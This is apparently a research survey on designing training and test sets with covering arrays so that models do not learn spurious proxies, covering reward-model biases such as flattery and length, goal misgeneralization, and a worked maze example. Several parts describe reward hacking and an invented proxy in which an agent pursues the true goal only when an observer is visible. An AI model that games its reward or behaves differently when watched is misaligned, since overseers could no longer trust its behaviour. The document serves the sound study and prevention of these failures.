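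Two yes-or-no features have four combinations, but the training sets in both studies contained at most three. No training example had the target without the cue, so the rule "require both the target and the cue" fits all the training data, however many counterexamples there are. Lovering and colleagues left this combination out because they thought the cue could realistically appear without the target, but not the reverse.

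The results suggest that models learn something like this rule. In most of Cruz and colleagues' tasks, adding counterexamples did not reliably improve GPT-2's reward on prompts with only the target. The small network in the first study also failed to recognize some of the harder targets without the cue. A covering array of strength 2 would have included the missing combination.

More counterexamples of the same kind cannot remove the correlation either. If they make up a share p of the data, and the rest is split equally between examples with both features and examples with neither, the correlation between target and cue is

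(1 − p) / (1 + p).

With p = 0.05 this is 0.90, and with p = 0.5 it is still one third.

### Larger models

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, with DPO and KTO, which learn from preferences. They created nine kinds of training set, each with a spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answers, in either 10% or 90% of the data.

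Raising the share to 90% often lowered accuracy, but on some mathematics tasks accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The preference methods did better than supervised fine-tuning in mathematics but worse at answering questions about documents, where their accuracy on some tasks was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with about 0.40 to 0.48 for supervised fine-tuning. Larger models may have been more robust, but the results were inconclusive.

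The experiment tested only two shares, so it can't show where a threshold lies. Its percentages also mean something different from those of Lovering and colleagues. In the sets with an added date or word, the pattern appeared in correct answers and never in rejected ones, so the remaining pairs diluted the proxy without contradicting it.

### When edits vary too few features

Researchers can also produce counterexamples by asking people to change an existing example just enough to reverse its label. The result is called counterfactually augmented data. In natural language inference, for example, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. If two children are eating pizza, it follows that "two children are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence reverses the label without changing the other words, so any cue in those words stops predicting the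 label.

The method resembles moving only the star in the two-box task, but here the correct answer depends on several features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why a model may not learn to use the features that the edits leave unchanged. For example, the number of children also helps determine the label, but it stays the same when an edit changes the verb and reverses the label. Across the original and edited examples, the number no longer predicts the label, so training encourages the model to use it no more than a spurious cue.

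The paper analyses the effect of edits in a linear model where every feature has the same variance. Training recovers the ideal model if the edits change all the relevant features, but the result can be worse than with no edits if they change only some. Under the paper's assumptions, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal, measured by the squared length of its mean.

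The edited set lacks a combination of factor values. Suppose a sentence follows only if its verb and number both match. Editing only verbs never produces an example where the verb matches and the number does not, so the rule of checking only the verb fits all the data. A strength-2 covering array for the two factors would contain that example.

Joshi and He tested this on real edits by training RoBERTa on one kind of edit at a time. Each of these training sets had 700 original examples and 700 edited ones, while the baseline had 1,400 ordinary examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each kind of edit in the test data.

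| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75 | 75 | 77 | 74 | 69 | 66 |
| Word swaps | 80 | 69 | 71 | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| Insertions | 68 | 79 | 71 | 66 | 55 | 70 |
| Phrase swaps | 77 | 76 | 75 | 71 | 67 | 70 |

Training on word swaps or insertions improved accuracy on the same kind of edit and usually reduced it on other kinds. The largest drop was on negation edits, where a model trained on insertions scored 14 points below the baseline. Training on phrase swaps worked better overall, probably because that category is broad enough to include many edits of the other kinds.

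Accuracy on a different data set, MNLI, rose as the researchers added kinds of edits one at a time while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. This is some of the most direct evidence that variety helps even when the amount of data stays fixed. The researchers reported only one order of adding the edits, starting with insertions, so the result doesn't show how much each kind contributed.

The edits also strengthened an existing proxy. Contradiction was already the most common label for sentences with negation words, and the edits made it even more common because adding "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another. On MNLI sentences that contained a negation word but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63% to 56%.

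Collecting more edits did not solve the problem. In the inference task, edited data beat the same amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, perhaps because people kept making the same kinds of change. BERT scored about the same on MNLI whether it was trained on edited or ordinary data, but RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70% with edited data and 74% with ordinary data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also reports that edited data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

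Larger edits may work better than minimal ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes machine-generated edits of film reviews that change more of the text than the minimum. Models trained on them did better on most tests with text from other sources than models trained on people's minimal edits. Training on people's edits still gave better results on tests that other people had written by making minimal edits.

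### Group balancing and reweighting

A developer who already knows the spurious factor can group the data by that factor and the correct label. Group balancing draws examples from every group equally often. Reweighting keeps all the examples but multiplies each one's contribution to the training loss by a weight.

In the preference data, people chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had a list. Giving the other 34.5% a weight of 1.9 would make list formatting uninformative within those pairs. But if people sometimes prefer lists for good reason, the weights would also remove part of the intended objective.

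Neither method can add examples to a group that has none. In a set of 2,000 examples with 1% counterexamples, 990 examples have both the target and the cue, 990 have neither and 20 have only the cue. Balancing these three groups makes each counterexample count about 50 times as much as any other example, but the correlation only falls from 0.98 to 0.5 because no example has only the target.

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of cues. In a preference pair, each cue can favour the first answer, the second or neither, so five cues have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Either answer can be the preferred one in each combination, which makes 486 groups. A sample of 2,500 pairs has about five pairs per group on average, so many groups are likely to be empty. Balancing each cue separately needs far less data, but a combination of cues can still predict the preferred answer.

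Edited variants can also guide the weighting of training examples. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules to change the surface cues in a training example while preserving the main content of the preferred answer. If the rules produce no valid variant of an example, it keeps its original weight. Like a covering array, the method therefore requires someone to list the cues in advance.

### Controlled variants for reward models

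Bharadwaj and colleagues used generated variants to measure and reduce a reward model's reliance on five cues: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote an answer to strengthen the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions avoids mistaking the general effects of rewriting for an effect of the cue.

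Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue. Averaged over the five cues, the reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for list structure, because people often liked lists too. On average, the correlation between having more of a cue and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models.

To correct this, they added pairs to the training data in which the version with the stronger cue was rejected. After fine-tuning on these pairs, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the version with the stronger cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

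The improvement was uneven, and disagreement with people rose for list structure and flattery. One possible reason is that the added pairs always put the cue on the rejected answer, which trains the model to penalize the cue. A balanced set would put the cue on the better answer half the time. Each variant also strengthens only one cue, so the tests do not show whether the models still respond to combinations such as a long list full of jargon.

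*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses two kinds of generated pair. For the first kind, a language model improves a rejected answer or degrades a preferred one along a single relevant attribute, such as accuracy, while trying to keep everything else the same. The second kind pairs the two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In the two-box task, the first kind would correspond to moving the star while keeping the cues fixed, and the second to letting the cues differ when neither box has a star.

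The second kind of pair teaches the model that a list doesn't count in an answer's favor if the answer is irrelevant, but it is still consistent with the rule "prefer a list when both answers are relevant". Ruling out that rule requires pairs of relevant, equally good answers that differ in format, or pairs in which the better answer has no list.

Other researchers deliberately add a cue to test whether a new training method keeps a model from relying on it. For *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers built 1,727 examples in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." was associated with correct answers. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports a similar test in which an ordinary reward model had a worst-case accuracy of 47%, about the same as random scoring. With a cue based on a concept in the text, that accuracy fell to 31%, well below random,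 as expected if the model follows the cue when the cue is wrong.

These two papers propose changing the reward model rather than using more varied data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does the same. Its reward model gave mathematical answers nearly the same average reward regardless of length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. Such methods could complement a covering array.

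### Do low-order combinations carry over to higher ones?

A covering array of strength 2 or 3 leaves out most larger combinations, so its usefulness depends partly on whether a model can extend what it learns from small combinations to larger ones. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, using language skills such as using a metaphor or reasoning about someone's beliefs. They had GPT-4 write short texts that each showed one, two or three skills, fine-tuned smaller models on the texts that succeeded, and then asked those models to combine up to five skills.

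The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tested on all 101 skills.

| Fine-tuning texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One skill each | 27 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| One or two skills | 51 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| One to three skills | 65 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| One to three skills, 8,000 texts only | 66 | 30 | 11 | 2 |

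Training on combinations of up to three skills improved performance on combinations of four and five, which the model had not seen in fine-tuning. The last row shows that more data alone does not explain the improvement, because the set with one or two skills had about 10,000 texts. Training on texts with three skills even improved performance on combinations of two.

The gains extended to skills that were never combined in training. The training texts with two or three skills used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills, while the other 48 skills appeared only on their own. The model's success at combining three of those 48 rose from 4% to 37%. A second model, Mistral 7B, improved from 8% to 49%. When Claude 3 Opus graded the generated texts instead of GPT-4, the scores were higher but followed the same trend.

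The training set covered nearly all pairs of skills, although it was not designed as a covering array. The 53 skills form 1,378 pairs, and each pair would appear about 12 times if the successful texts were evenly spread. Coverage of triples was sparse, because the 3,603 three-skill texts can include at most 15% of the 23,426 possible triples. This level of pair and triple coverage was enough for some transfer to combinations of four and five skills, though success dropped steeply with each added skill.

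Zhao and colleagues measured how well models combine skills. They did not test which of two rules a model had learned, so a model that combines skills well could still follow a proxy that involves four factors. They also used models from 2023 and did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

### Coverage by substitution

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *The Coverage Principle*) defines the coverage of a data set as all the inputs a learner can reach from the training inputs by swapping interchangeable fragments. Two fragments are interchangeable if they give the same output whenever the rest of the input is the same. "Coverage" has a different meaning in combinatorial testing.

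A stricter version counts two fragments as interchangeable only if they give matching outputs in at least k shared contexts. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on tasks with random rules, where swapping fragments was the main way to generalize. In one task, the first rule combined two of three input items, and the second combined the result with the third item. Each item had 50 possible values.

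With 5,000 training examples, every test input built from familiar steps was already within coverage at k = 1. But a model trained on 10,000 examples learned inputs with few supporting contexts much more slowly than inputs with many. Near-perfect accuracy required about 20,000 examples. Accuracy on inputs outside coverage stayed at about one in 50, the level of guessing, no matter how long training lasted.

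For n possible values per item, Chang and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind needs a number of random examples of order nᶜ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of values requires almost five times as much data. The exponent did not change as the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Having the models write out the intermediate result reduced the data they needed.

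A covering array can do badly by this measure. With three 50-valued items, the smallest strength-2 array has 2,500 rows, and each combination of the first two items appears in exactly one of them. Two such combinations can therefore share at most one context, which was not enough for reliable learning in the experiments. A designer who wants this kind of generalization needs each combination to appear with several settings of the other factors, which repeating identical rows would not provide.

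When the second item affected the output both directly and through the first rule, even models trained on almost all the combinations of familiar steps did not generalize fully in the usual training time. The random rules make this an unusually hard case, since real language has regularities that a model can use. Those regularities may explain why the transfer in Zhao and colleagues' experiment took relatively little data.

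### Coverage as a representative sample

Coverage has a third meaning in work on choosing a small subset of a large fine-tuning set. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) grouped examples into clusters by how a language model represents them internally. A subset has good coverage if its examples are spread over the clusters in nearly the same proportions as the full set.

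On three question-answering data sets, random selection often matched or beat five ways of selecting difficult examples. Subsets with better coverage also gave higher accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 in magnitude. But these correlations combine subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets tend to have better coverage and give higher accuracy anyway, which probably accounts for part of the relationship.

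Selecting one example from each cluster did about as well as random selection on those three sets. It helped more on Tülu 3, a varied mixture from which the researchers used 50,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5% of these examples scored 62.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when they were selected by cluster and 61.2% when they were selected randomly. Training on the full set gave 62.2%. On a programming test, random selection scored higher with 5% of the examples (36.5% to 31.8%), but cluster selection scored higher with 25% (40.2% to 37.5%).

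A subset with perfect coverage in this sense reproduces the proxy correlations of the full set. If 99% of the good answers in the full set are long, about 99% of those in the subset will be too. To break the correlation, a sample must deliberately over-represent rare combinations, such as short good answers.

"Coverage" also has other meanings. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), it means how likely a pretrained model already is to produce correct reasoning, which is a property of the model rather than the data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses "module coverage" for a condition on the training tasks, and studies generalization to new tasks rather than to new inputs for the same task. Evidence that "coverage" helps fine-tuning therefore supports covering arrays only if the study measured combinations of factor values.

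### Has anyone fine-tuned on a covering array?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of fine-tuning on a covering array with fine-tuning on a random sample of the same size. The digit study by Cody and colleagues comes closest, but they selected images containing missing pairs and did not build a complete array.

The result of such a comparison would depend on the size of the set and the source of the random sample. For the six factors in the first table, covering every combination of three factors takes at least 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 examples. A random sample of 90, with every factor set independently, would miss about 37% of the combinations that involve the topic and two three-valued factors. A random sample of 1,000 would have a more than 99% chance of including every three-factor combination.

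Fine-tuning sets often contain thousands of examples, so a covering array of strength 3 would add little coverage to a set whose factors were varied independently. It would add more compared with a random sample of existing conversations, in which length, format and correctness are already correlated.

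## How would one design such a training set, step by step?

The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the factors and the candidate proxies, and divide continuous factors into values.
2. Record which combinations of values are impossible.
3. Choose a strength for each group of factors.
4. Generate the array.
5. Generate many levels from each row, and set how often each row appears.
6. Hold out some combinations for testing.
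7. Test the trained agent, work out which combinations make it fail, and return to step 1 with any new proxy.

The example below applies these steps to an invented navigation game, using 12 rows in place of all 864 possible configurations. Nobody appears to have trained an agent this way, so the example is only an illustration.

### Step 1: List the factors and the proxies

An agent moves through a maze that a program generates. It earns a reward of 1 if it goes to a star before anything else, and 0 otherwise. Some levels also contain a grey ball, which is worth nothing. The designer lists eight factors:

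| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Star | North-west, north-east, south-west or south-east corner |
| Colour of the star | Red, blue, green |
| Ball | None, near, far |
| Light | Bright, dark |
| Observer | Visible, absent |
| Trail on the floor | Leads to the star, leads to an empty corner |
| Maze | Small, large |
| Start | Centre, edge |

These values give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2⁵ = 1,152 configurations.

The distance to the ball is continuous, so the designer has to divide it into discrete values. "Near" could mean that the ball is at most half as far from the start as the star is, and "far" that it is at least twice as far. A wide gap makes the contrast clear, and the generator can still vary the exact distance within each value. A third value, "none", means there is no ball. Using a separate factor for the ball's presence would create meaningless combinations, such as an absent ball that is near.

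If a program didn't generate the images or other data from factors, the designer may not be able to set any factors directly. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, suggest using metadata instead, such as a photograph's resolution or the time of day it was taken.

The designer then writes down the proxies that seem plausible, together with their order, meaning the smallest number of factor values that forces a wrong choice:

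| Proxy | Order |
|---|---|
| Go to the north-east corner | 1 |
| Go to whatever is red | 1 |
| Go to the nearest object | 1 |
| Follow the trail | 1 |
| Go to the star if an observer is visible, and otherwise to the ball if there is one | 2 |
| Go to the star, unless no observer is visible, the ball is near and the trail leads away, and in that case go to the ball | 3 |

### Step 2: Record the impossible combinations

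In the dark, the agent sees only the few squares around it, so an observer can't be visible. This rules out a quarter of the configurations and leaves 864.

A constrained covering array contains only possible rows and includes every possible combination of the required strength at least once. Deleting the impossible rows from an ordinary array doesn't achieve this. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) describe a shopping app in which customers can pay by gift card only for domestic, same-day deliveries, and international orders can't arrive on the same day. Their ordinary pairwise array has 13 rows, four of which break these rules. Deleting those four would also remove the only row with a $50 order paid by gift card, which is a valid pair. Their constrained array has 12 rows and keeps every valid pair.

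Constraints can also imply other constraints. If a visible observer requires light and light requires power, then a visible observer requires power. A generator has to derive such implied constraints, or it will search for rows that can't exist. Serra and colleagues show that two forbidden combinations for the same pair of two-valued factors either fix one of the factors or tie the two together. For example, if the game also never had a bright level without an observer, a level would be bright exactly when it had an observer, so no row could separate a rule about light from the same rule about observers.

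Forbidden pairs make the smallest array much harder to find. Even for two-valued factors at strength 2, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. In practice, designers use programs that find small arrays, but not necessarily the smallest.

The designer should forbid only impossible combinations and keep the odd ones. A trail that leads away from the star may look like a mistake in the level, but without such levels the agent could simply learn to follow the trail.

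### Step 3: Choose a strength for each group of factors

Five of the six proxies have order 1 or 2, so strength 2 is enough to expose them. The sixth has order 3 and involves the ball, the observer and the trail. The designer therefore uses a variable-strength array, with strength 2 across all eight factors and strength 3 among those three.

The extra requirement adds no rows here. Strength 2 already takes at least 4 × 3 = 12 rows, because every position of the star must appear with every colour. The group of three has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, which can fit into the same 12 rows. Strength 3 for all eight factors would take at least 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 rows. Adding the star's position to the special group and covering that group at strength 4 would take at least 48 rows.

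For larger problems, Moura and colleagues give a general upper bound. If the largest group has t factors and no group shares a factor with more than d others, then a suitable array exists with at most

[ln(d + 1) + t ln v + 1] / ln(vᵗ / (vᵗ − 1))

rows, rounded up, where every factor has v values.

### Step 4: Generate the array

Several free programs can do this. ACTS, from NIST, supports constraints and variable strength, and has both a graphical interface and a command-line version. CAgen runs in a web browser or from the command line. PICT is a command-line program from Microsoft, which reads a text file such as this one:

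```
Star:     NW, NE, SW, SE
Colour:   red, blue, green
Ball:     none, near, far
Light:    bright, dark
Observer: visible, absent
Trail:    to_star, away
Maze:     small, large
Start:    centre, edge

{ Ball, Observer, Trail } @ 3

IF [Light] = "dark" THEN [Observer] = "absent";
```

PICT uses strength 2 by default. The line in curly brackets raises it to 3 for one group, and the last line states the constraint.

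When all factors have the same number of values and there are no constraints, a designer may find a ready-made table in NIST's *Covering Array Library* (2016). Leithner, Bombarda and colleagues (2024) compared eight generators on 295 models at strengths 2 to 6 and found that the generators differ in capability, particularly in support for constraints.

The following array meets all the requirements:

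| Row | Star | Colour | Ball | Light | Observer | Trail | Maze | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NW | red | none | bright | visible | to star | large | centre |
| 2 | NW | blue | near | dark | absent | to star | large | edge |
| 3 | NW | green | far | bright | visible | away | small | edge |
| 4 | NE | red | near | bright | visible | away | small | edge |
| 5 | NE | blue | far | bright | absent | away | large | centre |
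| 6 | NE | green | none | dark | absent | to star | small | centre |
| 7 | SW | red | far | dark | absent | to star | small | centre |
| 8 | SW | blue | none | bright | visible | away | small | edge |
| 9 | SW | green | near | bright | absent | away | large | centre |
| 10 | SE | red | none | dark | absent | away | large | edge |
| 11 | SE | blue | near | bright | visible | to star | small | centre |
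| 12 | SE | green | far | bright | visible | to star | large | edge |

The array contains all 172 possible pairs of values and uses 1.4% of the 864 possible configurations. No shorter array could contain every pair, although a program may return a slightly longer one.

### Step 5: Generate levels and weight the rows

Each row fixes eight features of a level, and the generator chooses everything else at random, including the layout of the walls. These random choices must not depend on the row. If the generator placed a door beside the star in every level, for instance, it would create a proxy that the table doesn't list.

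Learning also depends on how often a combination appears. Lanus and Freeman note that early measures of combinatorial coverage recorded only whether a combination was present, and that methods for measuring frequency are still preliminary. NIST (2024) offers a free tool for comparing how often combinations occur in different data sets.

In the example, the proxy with three conditions fails only in row 9. If every row supplies the same number of levels, a skilled agent that follows this proxy has an expected reward of 11/12, or about 0.92. The proxy fails in about 8% of levels, below the share that ordinary training needed in two of the three maze games tested by Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

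Suppose the designer gives row 9 a weight of 4 and every other row a weight of 1, for a total of 15. The proxy is right in rows with a total weight of 11, so its expected reward falls to 11/15, or 0.73.

This makes row 9 more than a quarter of all training, and in row 9 the star is always green and always in the south-west. Keeping the weights equal and adding three rows is better. Like row 9, rows 13 to 15 have a near ball, no observer and a trail that leads away, but the star is red in the north-west, blue in the north-east and green in the south-east. The next table compares the expected rewards.

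| Rule that the agent follows | 12 equal rows | Row 9 with weight 4 | 15 equal rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the north-east corner | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Go to the south-west corner | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Go to whatever is red | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Go to whatever is green | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Go to the nearest object | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Follow the trail | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Go to the ball when no observer is visible | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
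| Go to the ball under all three conditions | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Both methods weaken the last proxy equally, but only the added rows do so without favouring green stars or the south-west corner.

The designer could also let an algorithm adjust the weights during training. It should favor rows with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best achievable reward, over rows with low reward. In a large, dark maze, even the best possible agent may often run out of time. An algorithm based only on reward would keep favoring such mazes, whether or not they exposed a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against the lowest expected reward can lead to goal misgeneralization for this reason.

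### Step 6: Hold out some combinations

Testing the agent on new levels from the 15 rows would show whether it can handle unfamiliar walls, but not unfamiliar combinations. Training has already penalized every listed proxy on these rows, and an agent that had memorized what to do in each row would also pass.

The designer therefore needs test levels with combinations that training left out. For example, if row 15 is bright, no training row has a green star in the south-east corner in the dark. Each pair within this combination appears in rows 6, 10 and 12. Testing the full combination shows whether the agent can put together what it learned from the pairs. The ball, the trail, the maze and the start can still vary, which gives 24 configurations to test.

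A harder test would leave a whole pair, such as a green star in a large maze, out of training. To do this, the designer adds the pair to the list of forbidden combinations and generates the training array again. Training can then no longer expose a proxy that fails only when that pair appears, so the pairs to hold out are those that no plausible proxy depends on.

The test should target exactly the missing combinations. In the digit experiment by Cody and colleagues, accuracy at 45 degrees was 18% on images with a missing pair, but 39% on all images from map regions that contained at least one such image. The broader test set also included many easier images.

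Lanus and Freeman describe a more thorough method, called systematic inclusion and exclusion. Researchers leave one combination out of the training data, train a model from scratch, and compare its performance on test examples with and without that combination. They repeat this for every combination, keeping the training set size and all other settings the same. In satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. Season affected only the share of aircraft found, and camera angle affected neither.

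This method can show which factors are worth keeping in the table. But leaving out each pair in the example once would take 172 training runs, and more to allow for differences between random seeds.

### Step 7: Find out what the agent learned

Suppose the agent goes to the ball in levels from row 9 and behaves correctly everywhere else in the 12-row table. Four pairs of values appear in row 9 and in no other row:

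- a star in the south-west corner and a green star
- a star in the south-west corner and a near ball
- a star in the south-west corner and a large maze
- a green star and a near ball.

Any of these, or the three conditions of the last proxy, could explain the failure. A covering array reveals that something is wrong but often isn't enough to identify the cause.

Locating arrays solve this problem for a limited number of faulty combinations. In the simplest kind, no two combinations appear in exactly the same set of rows, so the pattern of failures identifies the faulty one. Detecting arrays are stricter: every harmless combination must appear in at least one row without the faulty one. The agent succeeds in that row, which shows that the combination is harmless. According to Jin and colleagues, a detecting array also never makes a faulty combination look harmless, even if there are more faulty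 combinations than the designer assumed. For their shopping app, without the constraints, the covering array has 13 rows, the locating array 19 and the detecting array 24.

*Disjoint spread systems and fault location* (Colbourn, Fan and Horsley, 2021) explains that the theory assumes a limit on how many combinations are faulty and how many factors each involves. Learned proxies can easily exceed the first limit. For example, an agent that goes wrong whenever no observer is visible fails on "absent, small maze" and "absent, large maze", and also on "absent, trail to the star" and "absent, trail away". Either pair of combinations accounts for every failure, and no table can distinguish the two explanations. The designer therefore also has to consider single values, such as "absent", and prefer the simpler explanation.

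#### When the agent's behaviour varies

A trained agent may go to the star in one level and to the ball in the next, even when both levels come from the same row. It may also fail because it gets lost. The designer should therefore test the agent on many levels from each row and record where it went, not just whether it earned the reward.

Twenty levels per row are enough when following a proxy greatly changes how often the agent goes to the ball. Suppose the agent goes to the ball in 5% of levels by accident but in 80% when it is following a proxy, and the designer marks a row as faulty if the agent goes to the ball in at least 10 of the 20 levels. Accidental visits would cause a false alarm in about one row in 100 million, and the designer would miss the proxy in about one in 1,800 rows where the agent follows it. If the proxy raised the rate only from 5% to 20%, the designer would need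 several dozen levels per row for a reliable result.

A table can also include a safety margin, called separation. With a separation of 3, the sets of rows for any two explanations differ by at least three rows, so one wrong result doesn't change which explanation fits best. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) lists the shortest known arrays that locate one faulty pair among ten two-valued factors. These arrays have 19 rows for a separation of 2, 24 for 3 and 30 for 4, whereas a covering array needs only 6. Allowing for two faulty pairs is much harder. With 20 three-valued factors, a program that checked every pair of possible explanations would make over a trillion comparisons.

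An adaptive search is often simpler, because a simulator can produce new levels on demand. The designer starts with the configuration that failed and changes one factor at a time, which takes 12 new configurations for row 9. If the agent has learned the proxy with three conditions, it returns to the star when the designer removes the ball or moves it far away, makes an observer visible, or redirects the trail. The other changes make no difference, so the search identifies all three factors. The search works less well if the agent follows a vote of many cues, because there may be no single change that alters its choice.

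Each trained agent needs its own diagnosis, because agents that differ only in their random seed can learn different rules. Lanus and Freeman wrote in May 2025 that they knew of no work applying combinatorial fault location to AI systems, so there is no record yet of how well these methods work on trained agents.

### When the deciding situation never occurs

Unlike a software test, which usually fixes the whole input, a row in the table fixes only how a level begins, and the agent's actions determine what happens next. In a level from row 9, the agent might take a corridor that leads to the star without seeing the ball. An agent that would have gone to the ball if it had seen it then earns the full reward, so the level provides no evidence against the proxy.

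This can undo the weighting in step 5. In the 15-row table, the last proxy should fail in four rows, or 27% of levels. If the ball comes into view in only 30% of the levels from those rows, the proxy fails in 8% of all levels. Its expected reward rises from 0.73 to 0.92, the same as before the designer added the three rows. The share of levels where the ball comes into view can also change during training, because the agent wanders the maze at first and takes the shortest route once it is skilled.

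The most direct check is to record how often the deciding situation occurs, which here means that the agent has a nearby ball in view, no observer is present, and a trail leads away. If the situation is too rare, the generator can place the ball on the route to the star or start some levels with the ball already in view.

Broader checks measure which states the agent visits. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) compared several testing tools by dividing each environment's continuous variables into intervals and counting how many of the resulting states each tool reached. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) includes a measure closer to a covering array, the share of pairs or larger combinations of state values that the tests visit. These measures can reveal gaps nobody thought to look for, but high coverage doesn't guarantee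 that the agent has faced the one situation that separates a proxy from the intended objective.

Another approach is to fix the settings in a row of the array and then search for failures. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) does this in a driving simulator. The array covers combinations of discrete settings, such as the model of a vehicle. The search then varies continuous settings and the paths of other road users to find cases where the car breaks a formal safety requirement. The framework is for testing, but a designer could add the cases it finds to a training set.

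#### Covering the order of events

Sometimes the order of events matters. An agent might behave well if the observer leaves after the ball appears, but not if the observer leaves first. A sequence covering array is a list of orderings in which any t events occur in every possible order at least once, possibly with other events in between.

At strength 2, one ordering and its reverse are enough for any number of events. At strength 3, any three events have six possible orders, so the list needs at least six orderings. Six are enough for four events:

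| Level | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Door opens | Observer leaves | Ball appears | Trail fades |
| 2 | Observer leaves | Door opens | Trail fades | Ball appears |
| 3 | Ball appears | Door opens | Trail fades | Observer leaves |
| 4 | Ball appears | Observer leaves | Trail fades | Door opens |
| 5 | Trail fades | Door opens | Ball appears | Observer leaves |
| 6 | Trail fades | Observer leaves | Ball appears | Door opens |

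Including every possible ordering of the four events would take 24 levels. *Perfect sequence covering arrays* (2020) notes that the minimum number of orderings grows only logarithmically with the number of events when t is fixed. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) describes versions that exclude impossible orders, repeat events or leave some out.

The generator can schedule events it controls, such as the observer leaving, but not the agent's own actions, such as picking up a key. It has to keep the star out of reach until the last scheduled event, or a fast agent will finish the level before the sequence is complete. For the agent's actions, the designer can check the records of past levels for orders of events that never occurred. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) credits Kuhn and Higdon with a measure of this kind, called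 t-way sequence coverage.

### Adapting the steps to a fine-tuning set

In a templated fine-tuning set, each row becomes an instruction for writing examples. The six factors from the previous section (topic, length, tone, the user's opinion, format and correctness) have 1,620 configurations, but 30 rows are enough to cover every pair of factor values. A row might specify a short, blunt, incorrect answer about history, written as a list, to a user whose opinion is right. A person or a language model can write many examples that fit this description.

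Steps 1 to 4 change little, but the designer should leave out factors that are determined by others. For example, the user's opinion and the answer's correctness determine whether the answer agrees with the user, so listing agreement as a seventh factor would only add impossible combinations.

In step 5, the designer should measure the values in the finished text and calculate coverage from those, because a request for a short, blunt answer may produce a long, friendly one. The template can also become a proxy. If all the incorrect answers come from one template, a model can recognize them by their wording. The designer can avoid this by using several templates for every row or by making the template a factor. In step 6, the designer can then hold out whole templates as well as combinations.

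Cody and colleagues found that choosing individual examples to supply missing pairs did not help their digit classifier, but Lanus and Freeman cite an experiment in which a similar method worked. Researchers retrained a model on its original images plus a few from a new setting. The model was more accurate when they chose those few to supply missing combinations than when they chose the same number at random. Both results come from image classifiers, so they are only a rough guide for text.

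Step 7 is easier than in a game because the designer can change one part of a prompt at a time and sample many answers. Every planned situation also occurs when the training set fixes both the prompt and the answer. In reinforcement learning on long conversations, some planned situations may never occur, because the model's earlier replies influence what the user says next. For example, a conversation meant to test whether the model will correct a mistaken user doesn't test this if the model's first reply leads the user to change the subject.

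## Which proxies can no set of environments break?

A covering array breaks a proxy only if the designer has listed the factors involved, can build configurations that separate the proxy from the intended goal, and can reward the intended choice in them. For some proxies, one of these conditions fails. The hardest to break is "do whatever earns the highest score", which by definition matches the reward in every environment. Many partial remedies change the labels, the instructions or the oversight after deployment rather than the environments.

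### Factors nobody listed

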